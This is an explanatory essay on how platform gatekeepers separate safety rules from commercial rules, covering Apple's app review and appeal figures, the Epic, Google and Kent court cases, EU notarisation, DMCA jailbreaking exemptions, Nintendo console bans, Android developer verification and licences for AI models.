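Most developers who think Apple has made a mistake appeal to Apple itself, and few succeed. The table gives Apple's published figures for 2025.

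| | Decisions | Appeals | Restored | Restored as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps removed from the store | 166,899 | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
| Developer accounts terminated | 193,035 | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |

Apple says most of these appeals fail because they concern apps it removed for fraud or illegality, or accounts it removed for fraud. The table leaves out apps that Apple rejected before release. Kosmynka testified in 2021 that developers appeal less than 1 percent of those rejections and that Apple upholds most of the ones they appeal. AppleInsider reported that Kosmynka took this as a sign that mistakes are rare.

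Apple restores about two apps for every 100 developers who appeal. This could mean that its bans are mostly correct, since a careful appeals board would restore about that many if the other 98 developers were scammers. But a board that barely read the appeals could produce the same figure. Apple decides the appeals against its own decisions, and an honest developer may not know what evidence Apple has and will struggle to rebut it.

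Apple restored 14 apps after 430 appeals in Canada, or 3.3 percent, but only 11 after 1,571 appeals in Türkiye, or 0.7 percent. This difference doesn't establish how often review blocks harmless software, because the Turkish cases may have involved more fraud, or Turkish developers may have found it harder to argue with an American company.

The small number of appeals is even weaker evidence, because a rejected developer usually has an easier option. According to documents from the trial, 14 percent of rejections were requests for more information and about 10 percent concerned bugs. Few developers would appeal those rejections when they could send the information or fix the bug. Some will also change an app that was fine, because appealing would take longer.

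The email app Hey shows how a dispute can end without a clear verdict. Apple approved the app in 2020 and then blocked its updates because it didn't offer a subscription through Apple's payment system. Its maker, Basecamp, added a free version, and Apple let the updates through. Apple could count the new version as a developer fixing a violation, even though Basecamp had objected to the block.

A better test would have outside reviewers judge a random sample of the apps Apple had ruled on, without knowing what Apple had decided. If they found 200 of 1,000 rejections unjustified, the estimated share of unjustified rejections would be about 20 percent, give or take 2.5 percentage points, and would cover rejections that nobody appealed. If they found only five, Kosmynka's confidence would look well founded.

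The outsiders would need to record separately whether an app broke a rule and whether it could have hurt anyone, since an app like Replit might break a rule without being dangerous. At least two people should judge each app. If they often disagreed about what was "creepy", the rule would be more at fault than Apple's reviewers. The sample would also have to include approved apps, because developers don't appeal against approvals. The outsiders should check those apps again some months after release, since hidden features might have appeared by then.

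### A worked example with invented numbers

When harmful apps are rare, even a fairly accurate review process will block many more harmless apps than harmful ones. Suppose developers make 9.1 million submissions, which is close to Apple's total for 2025, and 1 percent are harmful. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the harmful submissions and wrongly reject 5 percent of the harmless ones. These percentages are invented.

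| | Submitted | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91,000 | 81,900 | 9,100 |
| Harmless | 9,009,000 | 450,450 | 8,558,550 |
| Total | 9,100,000 | 532,350 | 8,567,650 |

Reviewers approve about 9,100 harmful submissions and reject about 450,000 harmless ones. Roughly 85 percent of the rejected submissions are harmless, even though reviewers approve 95 percent of harmless submissions. Harmless submissions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5 percent error rate among them produces many wrongful rejections.

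These figures are not estimates of Apple's performance. "Harmless" here includes apps that crash or are unfinished, which a store has good reason to reject. Many rejected developers would also pass review on a second attempt.

Stricter review would miss fewer harmful submissions but block more harmless ones. Suppose reviewers caught 99 percent of harmful submissions but rejected 10 percent of harmless ones. Only 910 harmful submissions would pass, 8,190 fewer than before, but the store would block about 900,000 harmless ones, twice as many as before. That is about 55 more harmless submissions blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. This might be worthwhile if the harmful app made fake nude images of real people and a wrongly rejected developer lost only a day, but it would be harder to defend if the harm was an overpriced subscription and the rejection put a small company out of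 business. A model provider that screens fine-tuning jobs faces the same choice if only a few of its customers are dangerous.

The example also shows why missed harm is harder to measure than false rejections. An auditor would find about 850 harmless submissions in a random sample of 1,000 rejected ones, but would expect to find only one harmful submission in a random sample of 1,000 approved ones, and might well find none. To estimate missed harm, the auditor would need to sample tens of thousands of approved submissions or concentrate on categories where harm is more likely, such as face-swapping apps.

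## Where have courts and regulators separated safety rules from commercial rules?

Courts and regulators have had to decide which of Apple's rules can be justified on safety grounds. American judges accepted most of Apple's control over which apps can be installed on iPhones, but rejected its ban on developers telling users about other ways to pay. A British tribunal also rejected Apple's exclusive control over distribution.

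### The hidden payment option in Fortnite

Fortnite is free to play, and Epic makes money by selling digital items in the game, such as costumes and dances. On iPhones these sales went through Apple's payment system, and Apple kept 30 percent. On 13 August 2020 Epic switched on a second payment option that paid Epic directly and gave players a discount of about 20 percent. Epic had included the code for this option in an update that Apple approved earlier that month, but had not told the reviewers what the code did. Apple removed Fortnite within hours, and Epic sued the same day.

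Epic hid a feature from Apple's reviewers so that it could offer a lower price, but scammers use the same tactic. Apple therefore had a safety complaint, because hiding a feature from reviewers is a safety problem whatever the feature does, and a separate commercial complaint that Epic had stopped paying commission.

Apple ended Epic's licence on 28 August after Epic did not remove the payment option. It also threatened to close the account behind Unreal Engine, a toolkit that Epic licenses to other studios through a Swiss subsidiary. Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred Apple from closing that account while the case was pending, because the subsidiary had not broken its own agreement and the studios were not involved in the dispute. She let the ban on Fortnite stand because Epic could have ended it by following the contract.

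### What the 2021 judgment accepted

Epic admitted the breach, and the judge ruled in September 2021 that Apple had ended the licence lawfully. She also confirmed that Apple's contracts let it end the licences of Epic's affiliates, so the protection for Unreal Engine had been temporary.

Epic mainly argued that Apple held a monopoly over app distribution and payments on its own devices. Apple replied that it competed with every seller of video games. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both descriptions and defined the market as mobile gaming transactions. Apple had more than 55 percent of that market and "extraordinarily high profit margins", but Epic had not proved other elements of a monopoly claim, such as barriers that keep competitors out.

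Apple also defended its App Store requirement on security grounds, citing App Review. In an American antitrust case like this one, the plaintiff first shows that a restriction harms competition, and the defendant then shows that it has some benefit. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive rule would provide much the same benefit. Epic proposed a system like the Mac's, in which Apple would check apps but developers could distribute them anywhere. The judge thought this feasible but found that Epic had not shown that it would work as well or how Apple would be paid. The rule that apps must come through the App Store survived, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the result in 2023.

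Apple could also keep requiring developers to use its payment system for digital purchases inside apps. The judge described that system as the way Apple collects its licensing fee, which is a commercial reason. American competition law does not forbid companies from making rules to earn money, so a rule can fail as a safety measure and still be legal.

Apple lost on its anti-steering rules, which barred apps from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led users to another way of paying. Developers also could not use email addresses collected through an app to tell users about other payment options. The judge found that the rules hid critical information from consumers. If players don't know that the same costume is cheaper on Epic's website, the lower price puts little pressure on Apple's 30 percent commission.

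The judge applied California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers conduct that threatens to become an antitrust violation as well as conduct that already is one. Epic could therefore win on this point even though it had lost its antitrust claims. She ordered Apple to stop prohibiting any developer in the American store from using the links and buttons.

### The 27 percent fee

The order took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the first round of appeals. Apple then allowed links to outside payment sites but charged a commission on anything a user bought within seven days of following a link. The standard rate was 27 percent, and IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) lists a lowest rate of 12 percent.

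According to the later rulings, reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Apple set this fee by taking its usual 30 percent and subtracting 3 points for payment processing. Apple knew that processing would cost developers more than 3 points, so they would keep less from a sale through a link than from a sale through Apple.

Apple also studied how many customers would abandon a purchase if paying outside the app took more effort. Its staff looked for the point where a developer would lose more from abandoned purchases than it saved in commission. Apple then required a full-screen warning whenever a user tapped a link to pay outside the app. One employee had suggested the phrase "external website" for the warning because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". Apple also required each link to look like plain text and use one of five approved phrases. A developer could show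 the link only once in an app, and not on any page where users were buying through Apple.

By May 2024, 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links, and 17 of those had not previously sold anything inside their apps.

Apple told the court that keeping outside payment links away from its own payment pages reduced security risks. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no document from the time that supported this. When an Apple executive said users might confuse the two ways of paying, she replied, "Confusion is not a security risk." Apple reviewed every link before allowing it, and moving a link to another page did not change where it led.

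In April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court for violating her 2021 injunction, and banned it from charging any commission on purchases made outside apps. She found that a vice-president of finance had lied under oath, and she asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal charges. Phil Schiller, the executive in charge of the App Store, had argued inside Apple for obeying the injunction, but Tim Cook had sided with the finance team. Fortnite returned to the American App Store the following month.

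### What the appeal court meant by necessary costs

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. Apple argued that the original order did not mention commissions. The judges answered that a large enough fee has the same effect as a ban. They compared such a fee to Maryland's attempt two centuries earlier to tax a federal bank that the state had no power to prohibit.

But they decided that a permanent ban on all commissions went too far. Contempt of this kind is supposed to make a company obey, and the ban would have continued even if Apple had proposed a reasonable fee. They sent the fee question back to Gonzalez Rogers with recommendations.

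The judges said Apple should be able to recover what it genuinely needs to spend on coordinating external links, "but no more". They said it should also receive some compensation for any intellectual property that the links use directly. Apple's own payment system already uses most of that technology, so the judges wanted the fee for links to cover only a proportionate share of its cost. Apple could not charge any fee until the court had approved the amount.

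The opinion is less clear about whether Apple can charge for safety. The judges gave a fee "to ensure security and privacy for users" as an example of an acceptable charge, but they also recommended that Apple receive no commission for the security and privacy features it provides for external links. A footnote to that recommendation quotes Apple's description of human app review, so the judges probably meant to exclude the cost of review as well.

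They also corrected parts of the ban on Apple's design rules. Apple may stop developers from making their links larger or more prominent than Apple's payment button, but it must let them match that button. Apple may also show users a neutral message that they are leaving the app.

### The case at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal on only one of the two questions Apple had raised. The question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) is whether a court can punish a company for violating an order's "spirit" when the order does not address what the company did. The Court's docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), lists argument for 11 January 2027, so the Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

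The justices will not decide whether Apple's security reasons were genuine. A win for Apple would most threaten the finding on the 27 percent fee, because the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the order's text does not address commissions. The findings against the invisible buttons and the five fixed phrases are safer because both violated the order's text. The federal government supports neither side, but it shares Apple's doubts about punishing a company for violating the spirit of an order, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026).

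Apple asked the Supreme Court to pause the district court proceedings on the fee, and complained in its *Reply in Support of Application for Stay of District Court Proceedings* (2026) that Gonzalez Rogers was already using the "necessary costs" standard. Justice Elena Kagan refused on 13 August. Apple has proposed a standard rate of 15 percent on external purchases, with rates of 10 and 5 percent for developers in certain programmes, according to iClarified's *Apple Seeks Court Approval for 15% Commission on External App Purchases* (2026). Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reported that American developers were still paying nothing on these purchases in mid-November.

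The table applies these rates to a developer who sells a $10 item and otherwise pays Apple 30 percent. It assumes that card processing costs 3.5 percent, an illustrative figure, and that customers who give up on the outside site buy nothing.

| Way of paying | Developer keeps | Share of buyers it can lose before Apple's system pays better |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's system, 30% | $7.00 | |
| Link, 27% fee | $6.95 | None |
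| Link, 15% fee | $8.15 | 14% |
| Link, no fee | $9.65 | 27% |

At a 27 percent fee, the developer loses money on a link even if every customer completes the purchase. A link can be profitable at 15 percent, but only if few customers abandon the purchase, so the design of links would still matter after Apple had cut its fee. Apple's staff modelled cases in which up to 25 percent of customers abandoned the purchase, which would make a link unprofitable even at the 15 percent fee.

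### Why Google lost and Apple mostly won

Epic sued Google on the same day in August 2020, after Google had removed Fortnite from its Play Store for the same reason. In December 2023 a San Francisco jury unanimously found that Google had illegally monopolised app distribution and in-app payments on Android, even though Android phones let people install apps from outside the official store.

Part of the explanation is that the two companies kept control in different ways. Apple makes its own phones and has never licensed iOS to another manufacturer. Google gives Android to other phone makers, and Epic showed that Google had made deals with those companies and with large game developers that discouraged rival stores. A security argument for reviewing apps does little to explain paying a developer not to open a competing store. Google had also failed to preserve internal chat messages, and the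 judge told the jurors they could assume the missing messages would have hurt its case.

The jury also defined the market differently, as app distribution and payments on Android. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025 and saw no conflict with its decision for Apple, because the companies ran different businesses and the trials had produced different evidence. Google took the case to the Supreme Court, which dismissed it in 2026 without a ruling.

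Judge James Donato's order against Google let the company keep reviewing apps for safety while limiting its ability to profit from the review or use it to exclude competitors. Google had to carry rival app stores inside its own store, but it could check them and their apps for security problems and illegal content. The checks had to be comparable to those Google applied to its own store. If anyone challenged them, Google would have to prove that they were strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. Google could charge for the checks, but only based on their actual cost.

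### Kent v Apple

In Britain, Rachael Kent, an academic who studies digital technology, sued Apple on behalf of about 36 million iPhone and iPad users. The Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled for her in October 2025. It was the first time the tribunal had awarded damages in a collective case, according to Macfarlanes' *Competition Appeal Tribunal makes first damages award under collective proceedings regime*.

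The tribunal found that Apple had a near-absolute monopoly over iPhone app distribution and in-app payments. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Appeal Tribunal delivered judgement in Kent v Apple* lists three abuses: requiring developers to distribute through the App Store, tying them to Apple's payment system, and charging an excessive and unfair commission. Gonzalez Rogers had let Apple keep all three practices.

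Apple defended its restrictions as protection for users' security and privacy. The tribunal accepted that a platform could pursue such benefits but held that Apple's restrictions "cannot sensibly be justified as being necessary or proportionate" to deliver them (quoted in Hausfeld, *CAT rules unanimously in favour of Dr Kent against Apple's App Store*, 2025). Hausfeld, the law firm that represented Kent, puts the damages at about £1.5 billion. The tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal in November 2025, though Apple could still ask the Court of Appeal.

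The British and American rulings differ partly because the courts defined the market differently. The American court considered mobile gaming transactions, where Apple had serious competition. The British tribunal chose the narrower market of iPhone app distribution, where Apple had almost none, and so treated it as a dominant company, which the law holds to stricter standards.

The burden of proof also differed. In the American case, Epic had to show that a less restrictive system would work about as well, so real doubt about whether users would be just as safe under a looser system favours Apple. In Britain, a dominant company must justify restrictions that exclude its rivals, so the same doubt favours Kent.

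Kent may also have benefited from coming later. Apple's review of iPhone apps for other stores was only a proposal in 2021, but by 2025 Apple was doing it across the European Union.

### Notarisation as a practical test

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to permit other app stores, but it lets Apple take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the phone and its operating system. Apple responded with notarisation, which combines automated scans with a human check. Apple marks which of its App Review Guidelines still apply to apps outside its store, so it has had to identify which rules it considers basic protection.

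| Still applies outside the App Store | Drops out |
|---|---|
| No malware, and no downloading code that changes the app | Use of Apple's payment system for digital items |
| No collecting private data without the user's knowledge | Limits on pornography and other content Apple finds objectionable |
| No promoting physical harm | Limits on repetitive apps such as flashlights |
| Honest descriptions of the developer, features and costs | Apple's demand that an app be useful or distinctive enough |
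| No serious bugs or crashes | |

The left-hand column is close to what Apple's witnesses defended at trial as protection against malware and deception. Much of the right-hand column concerns taste, quality or money. Pornography is harder to classify. In February 2025 a pornography app called Hot Tub passed notarisation and appeared in AltStore PAL, a rival store. Apple objected that such apps endangered users, especially children, but under European law it could not keep this one off iPhones.

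Apple also uses notarisation in Japan, where the smartphone law gives it more room than EU law does. Apple can restrict outside apps to protect cybersecurity, privacy or young people if it could not easily achieve the aim in a less restrictive way. A rule banning pornography to protect children would therefore be easier to defend in Japan than in the EU.

Some developers accuse Apple of using notarisation, its remaining review of apps distributed outside the App Store, to protect its business. In June 2024 Apple refused to notarise UTM SE, an app that lets people run old computer systems on an iPhone. It cited guideline 2.5.2, the rule on self-contained apps that it has also applied to AI coding tools. Apple said the App Store's exception for some emulators did not cover notarised apps, so developers outside the store faced a stricter rule than those inside it. Apple approved UTM SE about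 a month later.

That July, Epic said Apple had twice refused to notarise its rival store because an "Install" button and a label about in-app purchases looked too much like Apple's. Apple could argue that this was a safety matter, since users might mistake one store for the other. But it soon approved the store and asked Epic to change the design later, so it cannot have thought the danger very serious.

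Apple has also continued to charge developers who distribute apps outside its store. Under its first European terms, developers owed €0.50 a year for each installation of an app beyond the first million, even if Apple neither distributed the app nor handled its payments. Its Japanese terms include a 5 percent commission on digital sales in apps from other stores. Neither charge depends on what it costs Apple to inspect an app.

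European regulators, applying a different law, reached much the same conclusion as Gonzalez Rogers had in California. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for limiting what developers could tell users about other offers, partly because Apple had not shown that these limits were necessary and proportionate.

### Telling the two motives apart

These disputes suggest three questions to ask about a gatekeeper's rule when its motive is unclear. None of them settles the matter alone.

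One test is whether the rule also applies to the gatekeeper's own products and to anyone else's that carry the same risk. Apple's full-screen warning failed this test because Apple showed it to people buying digital items on a developer's website, where Apple stood to lose a commission, but not to people buying physical goods from another company, on which Apple takes no commission. Apple's ban on links that carry information about the user also failed, because apps could use such links for almost anything except outside purchases. Equal treatment can be misleading, however, because if Apple charged its own music service 30 percent, it would be paying itself, while a rival like Spotify would lose the money. Unequal treatment can also be reasonable, since a company knows more about software it wrote itself.

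Another way to separate safety rules from commercial ones is to ask whether a narrower rule would protect users equally well. The answer was easy for the warning screen, because a short, neutral notice tells people they are leaving the app without frightening them. It was much harder for the rule that all apps must come through the App Store, and the American and British courts disagreed. Notarisation now makes a comparison possible. If iPhone users in the EU suffered no more malware and fraud than similar users elsewhere, the case for exclusive distribution would be weak. A fair comparison would have to look separately at people who install apps from other stores, because those who never do face little extra risk, and including them could hide a serious problem.

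The last question is whether the platform would drop a rule in exchange for a fee. In 2023 Apple considered two plans for obeying the American order. Under the first, Apple would charge nothing for links, but developers would have to keep them plain and away from Apple's payment pages. Under the second, developers would pay a 27 percent commission and could design their own buttons and put them beside Apple's. A misleading link doesn't become safer because Apple gets a share of the sale, so the second plan is strong evidence that the design limits were meant to protect revenue. Apple eventually adopted both the commission and the limits.

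A fee can also pay for protection, as it does under the order against Google, and then the amount matters. The cost of checking an app depends on how complicated it is and how often it changes, while a percentage commission rises with the developer's sales. Checking a game that earns $10 million may cost no more than checking one that earns $10,000, but a 15 percent commission on the first would bring in a thousand times as much.

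Judged by these questions, the original Fortnite ban was only partly commercial. Apple's objection to the payment option was commercial, because Apple would have dropped it if Epic had removed the option and gone back to paying commission. But Apple would have had reason to act against the hidden code even if the feature had been free, because a developer who activates an unreviewed feature defeats the review however much commission it pays.

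## Can a seller control what owners change after the sale?

Apple and Epic fought over what developers could do, but iPhone owners may also want to run software that Apple has refused or replace Apple's software altogether. Makers of phones, consoles and other devices restrict such changes with locks and contracts, and American copyright law makes it illegal to bypass many of the locks.

### Locks that outlast the sale

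Code signing would be easy to defeat if the owner could replace the operating system that does the checking. Makers prevent this by locking the start-up process. When the device turns on, it first runs a small program that the maker fixed in the chip at the factory. This program checks the maker's signature on the next piece of software before starting it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Getting round these checks to run unapproved software is called jailbreaking.

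Makers use contracts as well as locks to restrict what owners change. A buyer owns the hardware, but the maker only licenses the software and can attach conditions to the licence. The console agreement on Nintendo's support site lets the company install updates in the background without notice. It also warns that after an update, an unauthorised modification may leave the console permanently unusable.

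Updates can also take away something the owner paid for. Sony's PlayStation 3 originally let owners install the Linux operating system. Sony removed that option with an update in April 2010, citing security. Owners who declined the update lost online play.

### What American law lets owners change

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A phone's operating system is a copyrighted work, so people who break the lock on their own phones can violate section 1201 without copying anything.

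Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban will probably hinder some lawful use in the next three years, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2024).

Phone owners got their first DMCA exemption in November 2006, which let them unlock a handset to connect it to another network. The first exemption for jailbreaking came in July 2010. Filewrapper's *Copyright Office issues new DMCA exemptions* (2010) reproduces the wording, which allowed circumvention solely to make lawfully obtained apps work on a phone. The Librarian of Congress extended the exemption to most tablets and smartwatches in 2015, but not to e-book readers or handheld game consoles, according to IP Intelligence Report (2015).

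The table summarises some of the exemptions in force in 2026, from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*.

| Device | What section 1201 lets the owner do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, tablets and smartwatches | Run lawfully obtained apps or remove software | Circumvention must have no other purpose |
| Smart TVs | Run lawfully obtained apps | No unauthorised access to other copyrighted works |
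| Cars, boats and tractors | Diagnose, repair or lawfully modify functions | Transport and environmental rules still apply |
| Game consoles | Repair or replace the optical drive | The owner must restore the lock afterwards |
| Any lawfully acquired device | Research security flaws in good faith | Researchers must work in a setting designed to avoid harm |

An exemption removes one kind of legal liability, but it doesn't oblige the maker to cooperate. Apple can refuse to service a jailbroken phone, and it can fix the flaw that made the jailbreak possible. The exemptions also don't cover tools. Section 1201 separately bans "trafficking" in products and services for circumventing locks, and the Librarian of Congress can't make exceptions to that ban (Federal Register, 2021). An owner may therefore be free to jailbreak a phone even though selling the software to do it is illegal.

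Console owners have much less freedom. In 2015, the Librarian refused to exempt jailbreaking of home consoles, according to The TMCA's *New Exemptions to the DMCA*. The usual objection is piracy, because the lock that blocks unapproved software also blocks copied games. The repair exemption doesn't help owners of Nintendo's Switch, which uses cartridges and has no optical drive. Owners can do a little more with abandoned games. If a publisher shuts down the server that a game needs to confirm a copy is genuine, people who bought the game may modify it to keep playing locally.

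The current exemptions run until October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices, which the Office will reconsider from scratch after receiving new objections. Supporters of that exemption and of nine other proposals have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027.

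*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that Philips and the trade association AdvaMed were among the objectors on medical devices. AdvaMed told the Office that manufacturers license and sell servicing materials separately from the machines. The repair company Trimedx said that in one case a lock forced it to choose between the manufacturer's "inflated costs" and an inoperable machine. Eight weeks before the Office's notice, a federal appeals court had rejected the industry's challenge to the same exemption. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that the court treated such repairs as fair use, a lawful use of copyrighted material without permission.

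### Sony v. Hotz

In January 2011 George Hotz, a programmer already known for unlocking the first iPhone, published a key that helped PlayStation 3 owners run software Sony had not approved. The 2010 exemption covered phones but not consoles, and Sony sued Hotz, two other named people and up to 100 unidentified ones in federal court in California (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction*, 2011).

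The two sides settled within three months. Sony's general counsel said the company had sued to protect its intellectual property and its customers, according to PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011). Hotz said he had never meant to cause users trouble. According to JOLT Digest, he agreed to a permanent injunction that bars him from accessing Sony products without authorisation, circumventing their security or posting anything that would help others do so. He could owe up to $250,000 if he broke it, according to GameSpot's *Sony/Hotz settlement details surface*.

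The case settled, so the court never decided whether people may modify a console they own and publish how they did it. The injunction also came too late to contain the key, which had already spread online. Sony still had some leverage over other owners because it could release new system software and ban modified consoles from its online network.

### Nintendo's power to disable a console

Nintendo went further in May 2025, shortly before it launched the Switch 2. Under its new American terms, the company could make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the owner bypassed or tampered with the protections of Nintendo's account services (Fortune, 2025). Above the Law (2025) quotes a longer passage, which exempts conduct that the law expressly permits. The British version is less drastic, according to TechRadar.

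A legal commentator quoted by Startup Daily doubted whether it would be reasonable for Nintendo to disable a lawfully bought console over one pirated game when it could disable just the game instead. The commentator thought repeated piracy might justify disabling the console. Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate raised a similar problem because it disabled harmless apps along with the offending one.

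The bans that owners reported in 2025 cut consoles off from Nintendo's online services but left them otherwise working. Some of these owners had bought a used game or console without knowing its history. Wilson (2025), in *New Nintendo DRM bans consoles, makes users beg for forgiveness*, objects that the terms let Nintendo withdraw games, internet access and security updates at its sole discretion. Withdrawing security updates is hard to defend on safety grounds because it leaves the owner less safe.

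### Developer verification on Android

Android phones have always let owners install apps from outside Google's store. Google will still allow this but is making it harder to install apps from developers it can't identify. Developers must verify their identity and register their apps with Google, even if they never use its store. The rule applies to certified devices, which are phones Google has approved to run its apps and services.

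Google has narrowed the first stage of its plan. In August 2025 it announced that, from September 2026, every app installed in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would have to come from a verified developer (Google, 2025). When the rule took effect there on 30 September 2026, it covered only apps from participating stores, according to Google's *Android developer verification*.

The global rollout of Android developer verification begins in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). It will extend to every source of apps over the following months.

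Owners can still install an unregistered app from a connected computer, or through what Google calls an "advanced flow" on the phone. The second route takes several steps and a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Google designed these steps to resist scams in which a caller pressures the victim into installing an app. The wait gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone else. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without showing government ID or paying a fee.

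Google's rule resembles Apple's enrolment checks more than Apple's app review, because Google checks who made an app, not whether it is safe. This makes bans more effective, because a scammer whose malware Google has blocked can easily publish it again under a new name, but finding a new legal identity is harder.

Google's evidence for needing the rule is that malware is 90 times more common in apps from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, according to a daily.dev summary of Google's announcement. The ratio suggests that sideloading is riskier, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed or what share of malware identity checks would stop. Some criminals will use stolen or borrowed identities to pass those checks.

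Registered apps already account for more than 99 percent of Android installs, though a large number of little-used apps could still be unregistered. Owners can install unregistered apps through the advanced flow, so the campaign Keep Android Open overstates the change when it warns that Google will block them all "with no opt-out". Its worry about open-source apps is more persuasive. F-Droid, a catalogue of free apps often maintained by volunteers, has called the rule an "existential threat". Google has published a guide to registering such apps, but volunteers who have abandoned a project or want to stay anonymous may never do it. Google could also remove the advanced flow in an update.

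### Did the phone exemptions cause harm?

In 2009, when the Copyright Office was considering the first jailbreaking exemption, Apple told it that hackers could use jailbroken iPhones to crash mobile phone towers. No such attack is known to have followed. Jailbreaking did expose some owners to malware. In 2015 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a program called KeyRaider had stolen more than 225,000 Apple account logins from jailbroken iPhones. Most of the victims seem to have been in China, where the American exemption has no effect. KeyRaider is evidence that jailbreaking can be dangerous, but it is weak evidence about whether legalizing it in the United States increased the danger.

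Nobody opposed renewing the jailbreaking exemptions in 2024. Petitioners said owners used them to keep older devices working and secure. The lack of opposition is only weak evidence that jailbreaking is safe, because the Copyright Office focuses on copyright. When opponents argued that repairs by outsiders undermined medical safety standards, the Register replied that the Office generally doesn't consider other regulatory schemes. Still, phone makers could have objected and didn't, while medical device makers objected repeatedly.

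The exemptions have also helped people find flaws. Petitioners for the security research exemption cited work on voting machines, smartphones and devices used in finance. A lock protects users from attackers, but it can also stop independent researchers from discovering that the maker's software is unsafe.

The case for locks is stronger when a modification endangers other people. An owner who jailbreaks a phone mostly risks their own data, but someone who alters a car's brakes puts other road users at risk. The exemption for vehicles deals with this risk by leaving transport and environmental rules in force, so people can open the software but aren't excused if they make the vehicle unsafe.

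### Nobody owns a copy of a hosted model

In its 2024 review of exemptions, the Copyright Office considered a request from researchers to bypass safeguards on generative AI systems, such as account checks, to test for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on exemptions, supported the request. But the Copyright Office thought that most of this research was unlikely to violate section 1201, as NTIA later explained.

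The Register limited the request to hosted models and recommended refusing it. She acknowledged that the research mattered but found that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms. A provider could close a researcher's account even if the exemption were granted.

The rights phone owners have won are of little use to someone who pays for a hosted model, because the provider never sells a copy. The customer has nothing to jailbreak or repair, and can't keep running an old version after the provider withdraws it. Nintendo needed a clause about disabling consoles because it had already sold them, whereas a model provider can cut off a customer by no longer answering their requests.

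### Licences for models that anyone can download

A company that releases a model's weights is in nearly the opposite position. Ordinary computers run the weights without checking whether the company approved them. The company can set licence conditions and withhold the next version, but it can't switch off the copies people already have.

Many publishers have tried to restrict harmful uses through licences. The Responsible AI Licenses, used in 2022 for the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, list forbidden uses and require anyone who shares a modified model to pass the restrictions on. Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable use policy and require users to delete the model if Meta ends their licence for a breach. In its 2024 terms for the Gemma models, Google claimed a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no remote access to a model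 running on someone else's computer.

Other publishers don't try to control what people do with their models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short software licence that permits almost any use. OpenAI chose the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence for its gpt-oss models that August. Using these models to commit fraud is still illegal, but the licences add very few restrictions of their own.

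Publishers can also make people fill in a form before they download a model. On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, a publisher can require people to give their contact details and accept terms, and can approve each request by hand. The form identifies honest users and tells them the terms, but it can't stop an approved user from passing the file to somebody else. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights appeared online about a week later. Meta sent copyright complaints to websites, including one to GitHub over a tool for downloading the weights, but copies kept circulating.

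No court appears to have enforced the use restrictions in an open-weight licence. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military institute, had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta replied that its policy forbade this, but it had no practical way to stop the researchers, and they faced no visible consequences. The same month, Meta exempted American national security agencies from its ban on military use.

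Enforcement may also lack a firm legal basis. American courts have upheld open-source software licences, as in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008, because programmers own the copyright in code they write. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights probably have no such protection, since they are produced by a training process rather than written by a human author. If they are right, a licence may be only a contract, which would bind the person who accepted it but not someone who got a copy from a friend or a file-sharing site.

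Even if someone had accepted the licence, the publisher would have to discover the breach before enforcing it, which is hard when the model runs privately. The publisher has the best chance of enforcing the licence against a business that openly sells a product based on the model, because it can identify and locate the business, and the business has something to lose.

The threat of withholding later versions is also weak unless the publisher keeps them on its own servers or limits them to a few trusted customers. If the publisher releases the next version to everyone else, a banned business can get a copy from one of them. Where access is restricted, the threat could matter to a business that needs the newest model, because old weights fall behind quickly.

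### Model marketplaces since 2023

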